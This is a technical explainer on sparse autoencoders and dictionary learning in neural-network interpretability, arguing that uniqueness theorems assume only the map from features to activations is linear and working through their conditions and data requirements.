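# Which map is assumed linear when sparse dictionaries are claimed unique

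## Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning methods write each vector in a large collection as a weighted sum of a few vectors from one fixed list, the dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks work internally, apply these methods to the numbers a network computes between input and output. They usually do this by training a small second network called a sparse autoencoder. They hope that each entry in its dictionary will match one thing the larger network represents, such as the language of a text or the mention of a particular bridge. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain conditions, only one dictionary can account for a given body of data. These theorems are one reason to treat a sparse autoencoder's output as more than just one of many convenient descriptions.

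### Activations and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the results through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's outputs for an input x are its activations, h(x), a vector of length d. In a language model, x is a stretch of text, and the model computes such a vector at every token (a word or a piece of a word). Where a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the vector separately, researchers call the entries neurons.

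Individual neurons in h(x) are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image model Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

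Researchers therefore look for a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents. The feature value z_i(x) measures how strongly feature i is present in x. For example, one feature could be "this text is in French". This definition is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions without settling firmly on any, and works with the idea that features are what the neurons of a sufficiently large model would represent.

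A feature direction is the vector that a feature contributes to the activations when its value is 1. The idea has a precedent in word embeddings, the vectors with which language models represent words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen". That makes sense if gender and royalty each contribute a fixed vector. If a whole layer works this way, then

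h(x) = z_1(x) a_1 + z_2(x) a_2 + … + z_m(x) a_m = A z(x),

where a_i is the direction of feature i and A is the d-by-m matrix with these directions as its columns. The matrix A is the dictionary, its columns also go by the name of atoms, and the vector z(x) is the code for x. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that the activations of real networks have this form, at least approximately.

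### Superposition

The formula allows m to be larger than d. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, its features are in superposition. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a d-dimensional space, so some feature directions must overlap, and reading along one of them also picks up part of the others. This interference is tolerable if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active (nonzero) on any one input.

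*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension. Each feature value is 0 or 1, and the activation is h = z_1 − z_2. Reading the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second gives the right answer whenever at most one feature is active. When both are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as when neither is. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, this failure occurs on one input in 10,000. Similarly, with three feature directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, a ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly, but all three at equal strength add up to zero.

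Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained a small network to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As they made the features active less often, the network represented more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one just described. They thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

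Researchers now disagree about how much superposition large models contain. Polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it, since two perpendicular feature directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes make both neurons respond to both features without any superposition. Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original Inception examples, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for them. He estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are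 Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that neurons are as sparse a feature set as sparse autoencoders produce.

These findings weaken the case for replacing neurons with a learned dictionary, but they concern layers that have neurons in the strict sense. Much dictionary work targets the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Its coordinates have no special standing, because one could multiply the vector by an invertible matrix, reverse this in the weights that read it, and have a model that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues make the same argument about word embeddings. Directions in the residual stream therefore have to be searched for, regardless of what neurons in other layers represent.

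### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers can observe activation vectors, but not the dictionary A or the codes z(x). A sparse autoencoder estimates both together from a large sample of activation vectors; Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. We write D for its estimate of A and ẑ(x) for its estimate of z(x). The autoencoder processes each activation vector in four steps.

1. The encoder multiplies h(x) by a learned m-by-d matrix W and adds a learned vector b. The result is one score for each candidate feature.
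2. A sparsifying step σ sets most of the scores to zero, which gives the code: ẑ(x) = σ(W h(x) + b).
3. The decoder turns the code back into activations by a weighted sum of the columns of D plus a constant vector c: ĥ(x) = D ẑ(x) + c. No nonlinear function follows.
4. The loss measures how far ĥ(x) lies from h(x), and training adjusts W, b, D and c to reduce it.

In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, σ is the ReLU and the loss is the average over inputs of

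‖h(x) − ĥ(x)‖² + λ Σ_i ẑ_i(x) ‖D_i‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds an amount proportional to each active feature's contribution, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. The penalty includes the column length ‖D_i‖ because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making every code value smaller and every column longer.

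In a toy example with d = 2, m = 3, and b and c equal to zero, the columns of D are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the rows of W are the same three vectors. For the activations h = (3, 4), the encoder's scores are 3, 4 and 5. A sparsifying step that keeps only the largest score yields the code (0, 0, 5), and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which is exactly h. If the step kept all three scores, the decoder would return (6, 8), which is twice h.

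The code (3, 4, 0) also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, as do infinitely many others, because two equations cannot fix three unknowns. Sparsity singles out (0, 0, 5), which is the only exact code with just one active feature and has an L1 penalty of 5λ, against 7λ for (3, 4, 0). Bricken and colleagues stress that only sparsity makes it possible to recover a long code from a short activation vector. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and the encoder approximates it with little compute. They also chose the encoder because a more powerful solver might extract features that the network itself, with its simple layers, cannot access.

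The L1 penalty also favours feature values that are too small. In the example with λ = 1, the exact code (0, 0, 5) has a loss of 5, while (0, 0, 4.5) has a reconstruction error of 0.25 and a total loss of 4.75. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), compares alternative designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest scores on each input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some inputs get more active features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and gated autoencoders compute separately whether a feature is active and how strong it is. These designs change how the autoencoder computes a code, but the decoder is linear in all of them.

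Templeton and colleagues applied the method at large scale, training three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. The largest had about 34 million candidate features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. The researchers chose the number of candidate features in advance, so the figure of 34 million doesn't measure how many features the model represents. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

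### What it means for a dictionary to be unique

A low loss means that D and its codes fit the activations, but it does not guarantee that D is the dictionary A that produced them. Researchers can check this directly only on synthetic data, where they have planted the features themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite one such test with 128 planted features, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 features per input and 23.4% when it kept 50.

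Reordering a dictionary's columns makes no real difference if the code values are reordered to match. The same is true of doubling a column and halving its feature value, or flipping the sign of both where negative values are allowed. A dictionary is unique, or identifiable, if any other dictionary that reproduces the same activations with equally sparse codes must be the same dictionary with its columns reordered and rescaled.

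Uniqueness can fail even when the fit is perfect. Suppose one feature, "French", has direction (1, 0), another, "legal text", has direction (0, 1), and every input in the sample is a French legal text, with the two feature values varying between inputs. The activation vector (3, 4) equals 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), but it also equals 3.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1). If feature values may be negative, the second pair of directions can reproduce every other vector in the plane with at most two active features. No reordering or rescaling turns one pair into the other. For this vector, the L1 penalty is lower for the wrong pair, at about 5.7λ against 7λ when all directions have unit length. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the general rule that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features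 that always occur together.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) point out in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that the codes need not be unique even when the dictionary is. In the three-column example above, the codes (3, 3, 0) and (0.75, 0, 3.75) both reconstruct the activations (3, 3) exactly, and each has two active features. A full claim of uniqueness therefore covers both the list of features and their values on each input.

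Much of what researchers want from a dictionary depends on that claim. Templeton and colleagues steer their model by raising or lowering feature values, and in the French example an edit along (1, 0) and an edit along (1, 1) are different interventions. If both dictionaries fit equally well, the activations give no reason to call either one the network's own list of features. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, connect the problem to false discoveries, since sparse autoencoders, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random, untrained weights. Nelson and colleagues require only that independent training runs on unlimited data arrive at nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, even if these don't match the true ones. They find ordinary sparse autoencoders unstable by that measure,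 whereas Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, find many features shared between dictionaries of different sizes.

The uniqueness theorems concern vectors of the form A z, which are weighted sums of fixed directions. A deep network does not compute its activations h(x) as a weighted sum of anything in its input x. Many layers separate x from h(x), most of them with a nonlinear function, and Elhage and colleagues think the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. How can a theorem about linear combinations apply to such a network?

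## The maps between inputs, features and activations

The uniqueness theorems assume that the mixing map, from feature values z(x) to activations h(x), is linear. They don't require z(x) to depend linearly on x, so they can apply to a deep network.

Here, a map F is linear if it is additive, meaning F(u + v) = F(u) + F(v), and homogeneous, meaning F(cu) = c F(u) for every number c. Multiplication by a fixed matrix is linear. The ReLU is not linear because, for example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, but ReLU(1 − 1) is 0.

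The equation h(x) = A z(x) splits the network map into two steps, from x to z(x) and from z(x) to h(x). The second step, the mixing map, is multiplication by A and therefore linear, so if the network map is nonlinear, the features z(x) must be nonlinear functions of the input. This split is mathematical, and the network need not store z(x) anywhere as a separate list of numbers.

### Six maps

| From | To | Does the dictionary model assume linearity? |
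|---|---|---|
| Causes in the world | Input x | No; the model leaves this map out |
| Input x | Activations h(x) (network map) | No; it is nonlinear in any deep network of interest |
| Input x | Feature values z(x) | No; any function is allowed |
| Feature values z(x) | Activations h(x) (mixing map) | Yes: h(x) = A z(x) |
| Activations h(x) | Feature values z(x) (readout) | No; it may be linear or nonlinear |
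| Activations of one layer | Activations of the next | No; it usually includes a nonlinear function |

The first map, from causes to images, lies outside the network. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) treat an image as a function of a list of causes, in which one entry might be 1 if the scene contains an elephant and 0 if it doesn't. This map is not additive. Adding a picture of an elephant to a picture of a pink ball, pixel by pixel, gives a blurry mixture, whereas the two causes together produce a scene with both objects. Klindt and colleagues concede that assuming such a generating process is somewhat controversial. One can instead define features as quantities extracted from the input, which is all the dictionary model needs.

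They also compared activations in ViT-B/16, an image model. The activations for a picture of an elephant and a ball were close to the sum of the activations for the two separate pictures, and the same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and both together. In ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline in the activations, but not in the pixels. The combined picture is not the sum of the separate pictures, so this additivity is in the causes. Two nonlinear maps, from causes to pixels and from pixels to activations, can thus compose to a nearly linear one, and there are proofs that under certain conditions they must. Ten pairs of objects are weak evidence about the many thousands of features in a large model, but they illustrate the linearity at issue, which is in the map from causes to activations.

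The map from inputs to feature values can be as complicated as the network allows. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), a paper on how networks lose old skills when they learn new ones, describes a feature as a pattern in the input, often a highly nonlinear one, and a layer's activations as a linear combination of that layer's features. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns the map from inputs to features and the second concerns the map from features to activations.

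The readout can be nonlinear even when the mixing is linear. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that two older methods, non-negative matrix factorisation and k-means clustering, map activations to codes nonlinearly but map codes back to activations linearly. The same is true of a sparse autoencoder. Requiring the readout to be linear as well is an extra hypothesis, and it requires more neurons for the same number of features.

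The last map takes one layer to the next and is typically a linear map followed by a nonlinear function. Elhage and colleagues think linear mixing suits this arrangement, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out in a single step a feature stored along a direction. The nonlinear function then lets the next layer have features the previous one lacked, so each layer needs its own dictionary. For example, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), two neurons are enough to turn two linearly readable yes-or-no features into their AND and their OR, both linearly readable in the next layer.

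### An exclusive-or example

Suppose the input consists of two bits, x = (x_1, x_2), and a layer represents a single feature, the exclusive-or of the bits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The feature's value is z(x) = x_1 + x_2 − 2 x_1 x_2, and the activations are h(x) = z(x) a, where a is a fixed nonzero vector.

| Input | Feature value z(x) | Activations h(x) |
|---|---|---|
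| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | a |
| (0, 1) | 1 | a |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

If the activations were additive in the input, h(1, 1) would equal h(1, 0) + h(0, 1), but h(1, 1) is 0 and the sum is 2a. Allowing a constant offset doesn't help, because h(1, 0) + h(0, 1) would then have to equal h(1, 1) + h(0, 0), and the first sum is 2a while the second is 0. This is a classic limitation of linear units. Yang (2025) explains in the course slides *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks* that a perceptron, a single linear unit with a threshold, can compute AND and OR but not exclusive-or, while a network with a hidden layer can.

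Two ReLU neurons are enough for the hidden layer. Let n_1 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2) and n_2 = ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1). Then n_2 is the AND of the bits, n_1 − n_2 is their OR, and n_1 − 2n_2 is their exclusive-or. Computing z(x) requires the ReLUs, but the network then multiplies z(x) by a to get h(x). The dictionary for this layer has one column, a, and reproduces all four activation vectors exactly, with at most one active feature on each input.

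The result depends on taking the exclusive-or as the feature. If the features were the two bits, their directions would have to be h(1, 0) = a and h(0, 1) = a, which do not sum to h(1, 1). Adding the product x_1 x_2 as a third feature makes the mixing linear again, with columns a, a and −2a, but these columns lie on one line, so the activations alone are not enough to separate the features. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that whether a representation is linear depends on what one considers the features to be.

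The same thing happens in a trained network. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a small language model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes that distinguished black stones from white ones scored only 62–75%, while probes that distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. Ownership is the exclusive-or of the stone's colour and the player to move, so it flips if either one changes. A researcher who had tested only for colour might have concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

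### How the definitions treat the input

Elhage and colleagues, whose paper is the standard source for the linear representation hypothesis, define a linear representation by the weighted sum of feature directions given earlier. In the same passage, they say that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input and that only the map from features to activations is linear.

Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, returned to the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He quotes it without the sentence about the input because he is addressing a different confusion. The 2022 wording conflated the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. Olah keeps the second claim as the definition and divides it into two properties. Composition as addition means that the activations for several features are the sum of what each contributes.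 Intensity as scaling means that a stronger feature contributes a longer vector in the same direction. He also considers a third property, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but isn't confident that it belongs in the definition.

These properties all concern features and activations, and none involves adding or scaling inputs. Olah's revision therefore leaves the separation intact, though a reader would have to infer this from the 2024 note alone. He thinks most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change. But if composition and scaling failed, basic questions such as how to think about a network's weights would reopen.

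Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give a formal version. Inputs come from a set L of token sequences. A feature is any function z_i from L to the real numbers; it could record whether a text is a question, whether it is about dogs, or whether a number should come next. Feature values depend only on the text, so a feature exists whether or not any model represents it. The activations h are a function from L to d-dimensional vectors. A layer linearly represents the features z_1, …, z_m if there is a d-by-m matrix A such that

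h(x) = A z(x) for every x in L.

This condition restricts h but allows each z_i to be an arbitrary function of the input. L is a set of texts with no rule for adding one text to another, so linearity in the input is undefined for both h and z. Garg and colleagues separately define linear accessibility, which restricts the readout by requiring each feature to have a probe vector b_i whose inner product with h(x) equals z_i(x) up to a small error.

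The equation can be tested because it implies that two texts with the same feature values must produce the same activations. If their activations differ, either the list of features is incomplete or the equation holds only approximately. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses much the same set-up, in which both the activations and the strength of each concept are functions of an input drawn from some distribution. Lee and colleagues want that distribution stated explicitly, arguing that a claim of linear representation can be tested only once the researcher has named the model, layer, feature and data.

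### Does a nonlinear network rule out a linear dictionary?

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that neural networks are nonlinear, so a linear dictionary must be wrong. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a version of this argument. It writes observations as X = g(Z), where g is the unknown function that generates them from hidden variables Z. The paper argues that sparse autoencoders assume g is linear, whereas in most models g is highly nonlinear because of functions such as the ReLU and its smooth relative, the GeLU. It concludes that assuming linearity introduces bias and prevents full recovery of Z.

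The observations given to a sparse autoencoder are activations, and the hidden variables are feature values, so g is the mixing map. The autoencoder's linear decoder models this map, not the network map from text to activations. The network map is nonlinear because it includes ReLUs and GeLUs, but this doesn't determine whether the activations h are linear in the feature values z. The exclusive-or layer, for example, needs a nonlinear function and still has an exact linear dictionary.

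Zheng et al. mention the linear representation hypothesis, but they take it to concern relations within the space of Z rather than the linearity of g. Under the definitions of Elhage et al. and Garg et al., the hypothesis is about g, the map from Z to the activations.

The objection is stronger when someone describes one layer with the features of the layer before it. Suppose an earlier layer represents the bits x_1 and x_2, and the next layer consists of the neurons n_1 and n_2 defined above. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give the activations (1, 0), but the input (1, 1) gives (2, 1) rather than the sum (2, 0). Because of the ReLU, a dictionary for the second layer that contained only the two bits would be wrong. The layer still has an exact dictionary, with OR along (1, 0) and AND along (1, 1), so the ReLU changed the features but the new ones combine linearly.

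To be sound, the objection would have to show that the mixing map itself is nonlinear for the features that matter. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, notes that networks could use highly nonlinear representations, although the ones they learn tend to look strikingly linear. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists several kinds of counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis and concludes that it is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. Less theory applies where the hypothesis fails, and *Complete or Sparse* (2026) describes extensions of sparse coding theory beyond linear mixing as limited. Zheng and colleagues try to provide such an extension, and the value of their theorems does not depend on the argument from ReLUs.

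A dictionary that fits reasonably well does not prove that the mixing is linear. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) shows that dictionary learning tends to split hierarchical concepts because of what it optimises. The results of dictionary learning therefore reflect the method's assumptions as well as the network's behaviour.

### Does a unique dictionary explain the computation?

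A unique dictionary does not show how the network computes its features. If only one dictionary and one set of codes fit the data for a layer, this fixes each feature's direction and its value on every input in the data, up to order and scale. But different computations can produce the same values, so knowing a feature's values is not enough to know how the network computes them.

Consider two circuits for the exclusive-or:

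- ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 2 ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)
- ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2 − x_1)

The upper circuit counts the bits that are 1 and corrects the total if there are two. The lower one measures the difference between the bits. They agree on all four inputs, so two networks built from them would have the same activations, dictionary and codes. But the circuits differ on other inputs, such as (0.5, 0.5), where the upper one returns 1 and the lower one returns 0. No theorem about dictionaries could distinguish the networks using only their activations on the four original inputs.

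Dictionary learning has even less information, because it receives the activation vectors without the inputs that produced them. If the layer's only feature were "the first bit is 1", the sample would again contain the zero vector twice and the vector a twice, and the method would return the same column. Researchers later learn what a column responds to by looking at the inputs on which it is active. This describes z(x) but not the steps that compute it.

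Exclusive-ors in language models are a real example of this gap. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, researchers try to explain why linear probes can read off the exclusive-or of many pairs of features, including pairs with no apparent connection. One possibility is that the model computes many such combinations because some of them are useful. Another is that the combinations are accidental. If the model computes feature A slightly differently when feature B is present, a probe may be able to pick up the difference. The probe's accuracy is the same under either explanation. The participants don't settle the matter, and some expect both explanations to be partly right.

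Interpretable features are not enough evidence either, since random networks can also yield plausible ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores of how well a feature can be explained do not separate trained networks from random ones.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes a network's mechanisms from the activations that go into and come out of them. The network's weights and nonlinear functions implement the mechanisms, while dictionary learning decomposes the activations. Lee and colleagues separate the claim that a feature can be read linearly from a layer from the claim that the model uses it to produce its output. Testing the second claim requires intervening on the activations, as the steering experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet did. Those experiments provide evidence about a feature's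 effects, but not about how earlier layers computed it.

Even a unique dictionary describes only one layer and doesn't explain how the network computes z(x). Fitting dictionaries to two neighbouring layers narrows the problem but doesn't solve it. In the two-bit example, the earlier dictionary would contain x_1 and x_2, and the later one would contain OR and AND. A researcher would still have to examine the weights and the threshold in n_1 and n_2 to explain how the network computes the second pair from the first.

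## What the uniqueness theorems assume and prove

Linear mixing does not make a dictionary unique by itself. If h(x) = A z(x) and Q is any invertible m-by-m matrix, then

h(x) = (A Q⁻¹)(Q z(x)),

so the dictionary A Q⁻¹ with the codes Q z(x) fits the activations exactly as well as A with z(x). A uniqueness theorem therefore needs a further assumption about the codes, which Q z(x) must violate unless Q only reorders and rescales the features. For sparse autoencoders, that assumption is sparsity. An older method, independent component analysis, assumes that the feature values are statistically independent.

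### Why linearity is not enough

Independence does not make the dictionary unique when two features have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. Suppose their values are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the codes form a round cloud when plotted in the plane. Rotating every code by 45 degrees gives new feature values (z_1 − z_2)/√2 and (z_1 + z_2)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. If the columns of A are (1, 0) and (0, 1), a dictionary with columns (1, −1)/√2 and (1, 1)/√2 produces the same activation vectors from the rotated codes. Both dictionaries give the same distribution of activations, so more data cannot distinguish them. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) generalizes this argument to any number of such features and any rotation.

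Sparse codes remove this freedom. If only one of the two features is active at a time, every activation vector lies on either the line through the origin along a_1 or the one along a_2. A single column can only produce points on its own line, so any other dictionary that also uses one feature at a time must have a column along each line. The rotated dictionary would need both of its features for every nonzero activation vector.

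The lines can be recovered even when many points lie off them. In *Dictionary Identification*, Gribonval and Schnass (2009) generated 1,000 points from two nearly perpendicular directions, with each feature active 70% of the time, so both were active on about half the points. The L1 penalty still had its local minima only at the true pair of directions.

### The theorem of Hillar and Sommer

When there are more features and several are active at once, the activations lie on intersecting planes or higher-dimensional subspaces. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem for this case in 2006. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) proves a stronger one from four premises. Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of m.

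1. **Exact linear mixing.** Every activation vector in the data equals A z(x), with the same d-by-m matrix A for all inputs and no error.
2. **Sparse codes.** Every code has at most k nonzero entries, where k is less than m.
3. **Spark condition.** If two k-sparse codes give the same activations, they are the same code.
4. **Richness.** For every set of k features, the data include at least k·C(m, k) codes with that set as their support, and any k of these codes are linearly independent.

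Suppose another d-by-m matrix B, with its own k-sparse codes, reproduces all these activation vectors exactly. Then B is A with its columns reordered and rescaled, and its codes are the original codes with the same reordering and the inverse rescaling.

The requirement that k be less than m excludes the earlier example of French legal texts. In that example, both features were active on every input, so k equalled m and sparsity ruled nothing out.

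The theorem places no other condition on B, so B need not satisfy the spark condition. The 2006 theorem required B as well as A to satisfy it, and excluded data in which k + 1 activation vectors lie in a k-dimensional subspace that no k columns of A span. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that this exclusion basically assumes uniqueness, although they grant that it is mild in practice. Hillar and Sommer's theorem avoids the objection because its richness condition concerns only the true codes.

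In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) replace the finite list of codes with a probability distribution, which they assume is spread over every k-dimensional set of sparse codes, and reach the same conclusion. They point out that the model behind ordinary sparse autoencoders omits the spark condition and therefore lacks this guarantee.

### What the spark condition requires

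The difference between two k-sparse codes can have up to 2k nonzero entries. The spark condition therefore means that every set of 2k columns of A is linearly independent (or all m columns, if m is smaller than 2k).

The earlier dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) meets the condition for k = 1 because no two of its columns are parallel. It fails for k = 2 because 0.6 times the first column plus 0.8 times the second equals the third. The codes (3, 3, 0) and (0.75, 0, 3.75) therefore gave the same activations, since they differ by a multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1), which A maps to zero.

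When m is 2k or more, a layer needs at least 2k dimensions to meet the condition. Layers usually have enough. For example, Peng and colleagues train autoencoders on vectors of 3,072 dimensions. The autoencoders have 131,072 features, 128 of them active at once, so the condition requires at least 256 dimensions. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that almost every matrix with enough rows satisfies the condition, in the sense that the exceptions have zero volume among all matrices.

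But a network's feature directions are not a random matrix, and checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the spark condition is NP-hard. A faster test uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute inner product between two different columns of unit length. If μ(2k − 1) is less than 1, any 2k columns are linearly independent. For k = 128, μ would have to be below about 0.004. The Welch bound implies that 131,072 unit vectors in 3,072 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.018, so no dictionary of that size can pass this test, even if it satisfies the spark condition.

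According to Nelson and colleagues, it is poorly understood whether sparse autoencoders learn dictionaries with unique sparse codes. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) approaches the problem through the encoder, citing a result that a TopK autoencoder with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error must have a decoder that satisfies the spark condition. Real autoencoders have considerable reconstruction error, so the result does not apply to them. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead constructs decoders from sparse graphs and proves, under conditions on the graph and weights, that no two k-sparse codes give the same activations. The autoencoder's own codes are then unique, but the proof does not show that the decoder's columns are the network's feature directions.

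### How the proof works

The proof compares the subspaces that the two dictionaries can produce. For example, with three features in three dimensions and two active at a time, each pair of columns of A spans a plane, so the activations lie on three planes. Richness requires at least six activation vectors on each plane, no two of them parallel.

Suppose a rival dictionary B also reproduces the data with two features at a time.

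1. The rival has only three pairs of columns. Of the six activation vectors on one plane, at least two must therefore use the same pair.
2. Those two vectors are not parallel, so they span the whole plane. The rival's pair must span the same plane.
3. Repeating this for the other planes matches each pair of A's columns with a different pair of B's.
4. The planes of {a_1, a_2} and {a_1, a_3} meet in the line along a_1. The matching planes of B meet in the line along the column that their two pairs share. That column must be parallel to a_1.

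In an example from Hillar and Sommer, the pair {1, 2} matches the rival's {2, 3}, and {1, 3} matches the rival's {1, 2}. The original pairs share column 1 and the rival's share column 2, so b_2 is a multiple of a_1. By the same reasoning, the other intersections show that b_3 is a multiple of a_2 and b_1 is a multiple of a_3, so the rival has the same three directions in a different order.

For general k, the activations lie on k-dimensional subspaces. Intersecting these gives subspaces of dimension k − 1, then k − 2, and so on down to single lines. The spark condition ensures that two subspaces share only the span of their common columns. Once the dictionary is known, the same condition determines the code for each activation vector.

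Linearity is essential in the second step. If two activation vectors are weighted sums of the same k columns, so is every weighted sum of those two vectors, so a few data points can determine an entire subspace. If the activations for a set of features lay on a curved surface, a few points would not determine the rest of the surface.

### Too few codes

Cohen and Gillis show with nine activation vectors that some version of richness is necessary. Their example has two different dictionaries, each with three columns in three dimensions. Each pair of columns spans a plane, so each dictionary defines three planes. Every plane of the first dictionary meets every plane of the second in a line, which gives nine lines. One activation vector lies on each line, and therefore on a plane from each dictionary, so both dictionaries reproduce all nine vectors with at most two active features.

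The example contradicted a published theorem by Georgiev and colleagues that three suitable vectors on each plane were enough for uniqueness. Vectors drawn at random from the first dictionary's planes would almost never have this arrangement, and adding one more vector to any of those planes makes that dictionary unique. The same construction with four features, three active at a time, gives 32 vectors that two dictionaries fit equally well.

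Hillar and Sommer avoid such coincidences by requiring many codes on every support, for a total of k·C(m, k)², or 72 for four features with two active. They also prove that k + 1 random codes on each support are enough with probability one, which lowers the total to 18 in this case.

### Noise and the amount of data

Real activations are unlikely to fit a sparse linear model exactly. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the theorem to data with errors. Suppose each activation vector is within a distance η of A z(x), and a rival dictionary with k-sparse codes also fits the data to within η. If η is small enough, each column of the rival, after reordering and rescaling, lies within 2C_1η of a column of A. The constant C_1 depends on the dictionary and the codes, and is large when the relevant subspaces meet at small angles.

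So small errors in the fit lead to proportionally small errors in the dictionary. The effect of large errors is much less clear. The theorem applies only if the errors are below the threshold, and the autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet may leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. It is hard to check whether their errors are small enough, because there is no known efficient way to compute C_1 in general.

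Garfinkle and Hillar also weaken richness. The data need not contain every combination of k features. It is enough that each feature belongs to the same number of the supports that occur, and that the supports containing a given feature have nothing else in common. With four features and k = 2, the supports {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} will do. Feature 1, for instance, is the only one in both {1, 2} and {4, 1}. Each support then needs (k − 1)·C(m, k) + 1 codes, which is 7 here. This gives a total of

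N = m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m = 28.

The totals grow quickly:

| Features m | Active at once k | Possible supports C(m, k) | N in Hillar and Sommer | N in Garfinkle and Hillar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 72 | 28 |
| 10 | 3 | 120 | 43,200 | 2,410 |
| 100 | 5 | about 75 million | about 3 × 10¹⁶ | about 30 billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 3 × 10²³ | about 7 × 10⁴⁷ | about 2 × 10²⁷ |

With 100 features and five active at once, the smaller figure is almost four times the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used. For an autoencoder with 131,072 features and 128 active, the figure has more than 440 digits, so no dataset could satisfy the requirement.

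These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer samples may be enough. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations with small sets of supports, the probability that their argument succeeds rose quickly toward one once N passed a small fraction of the guaranteed number. For a fixed k, their formula also grows only as a power of m. How many samples are necessary remains an open problem.

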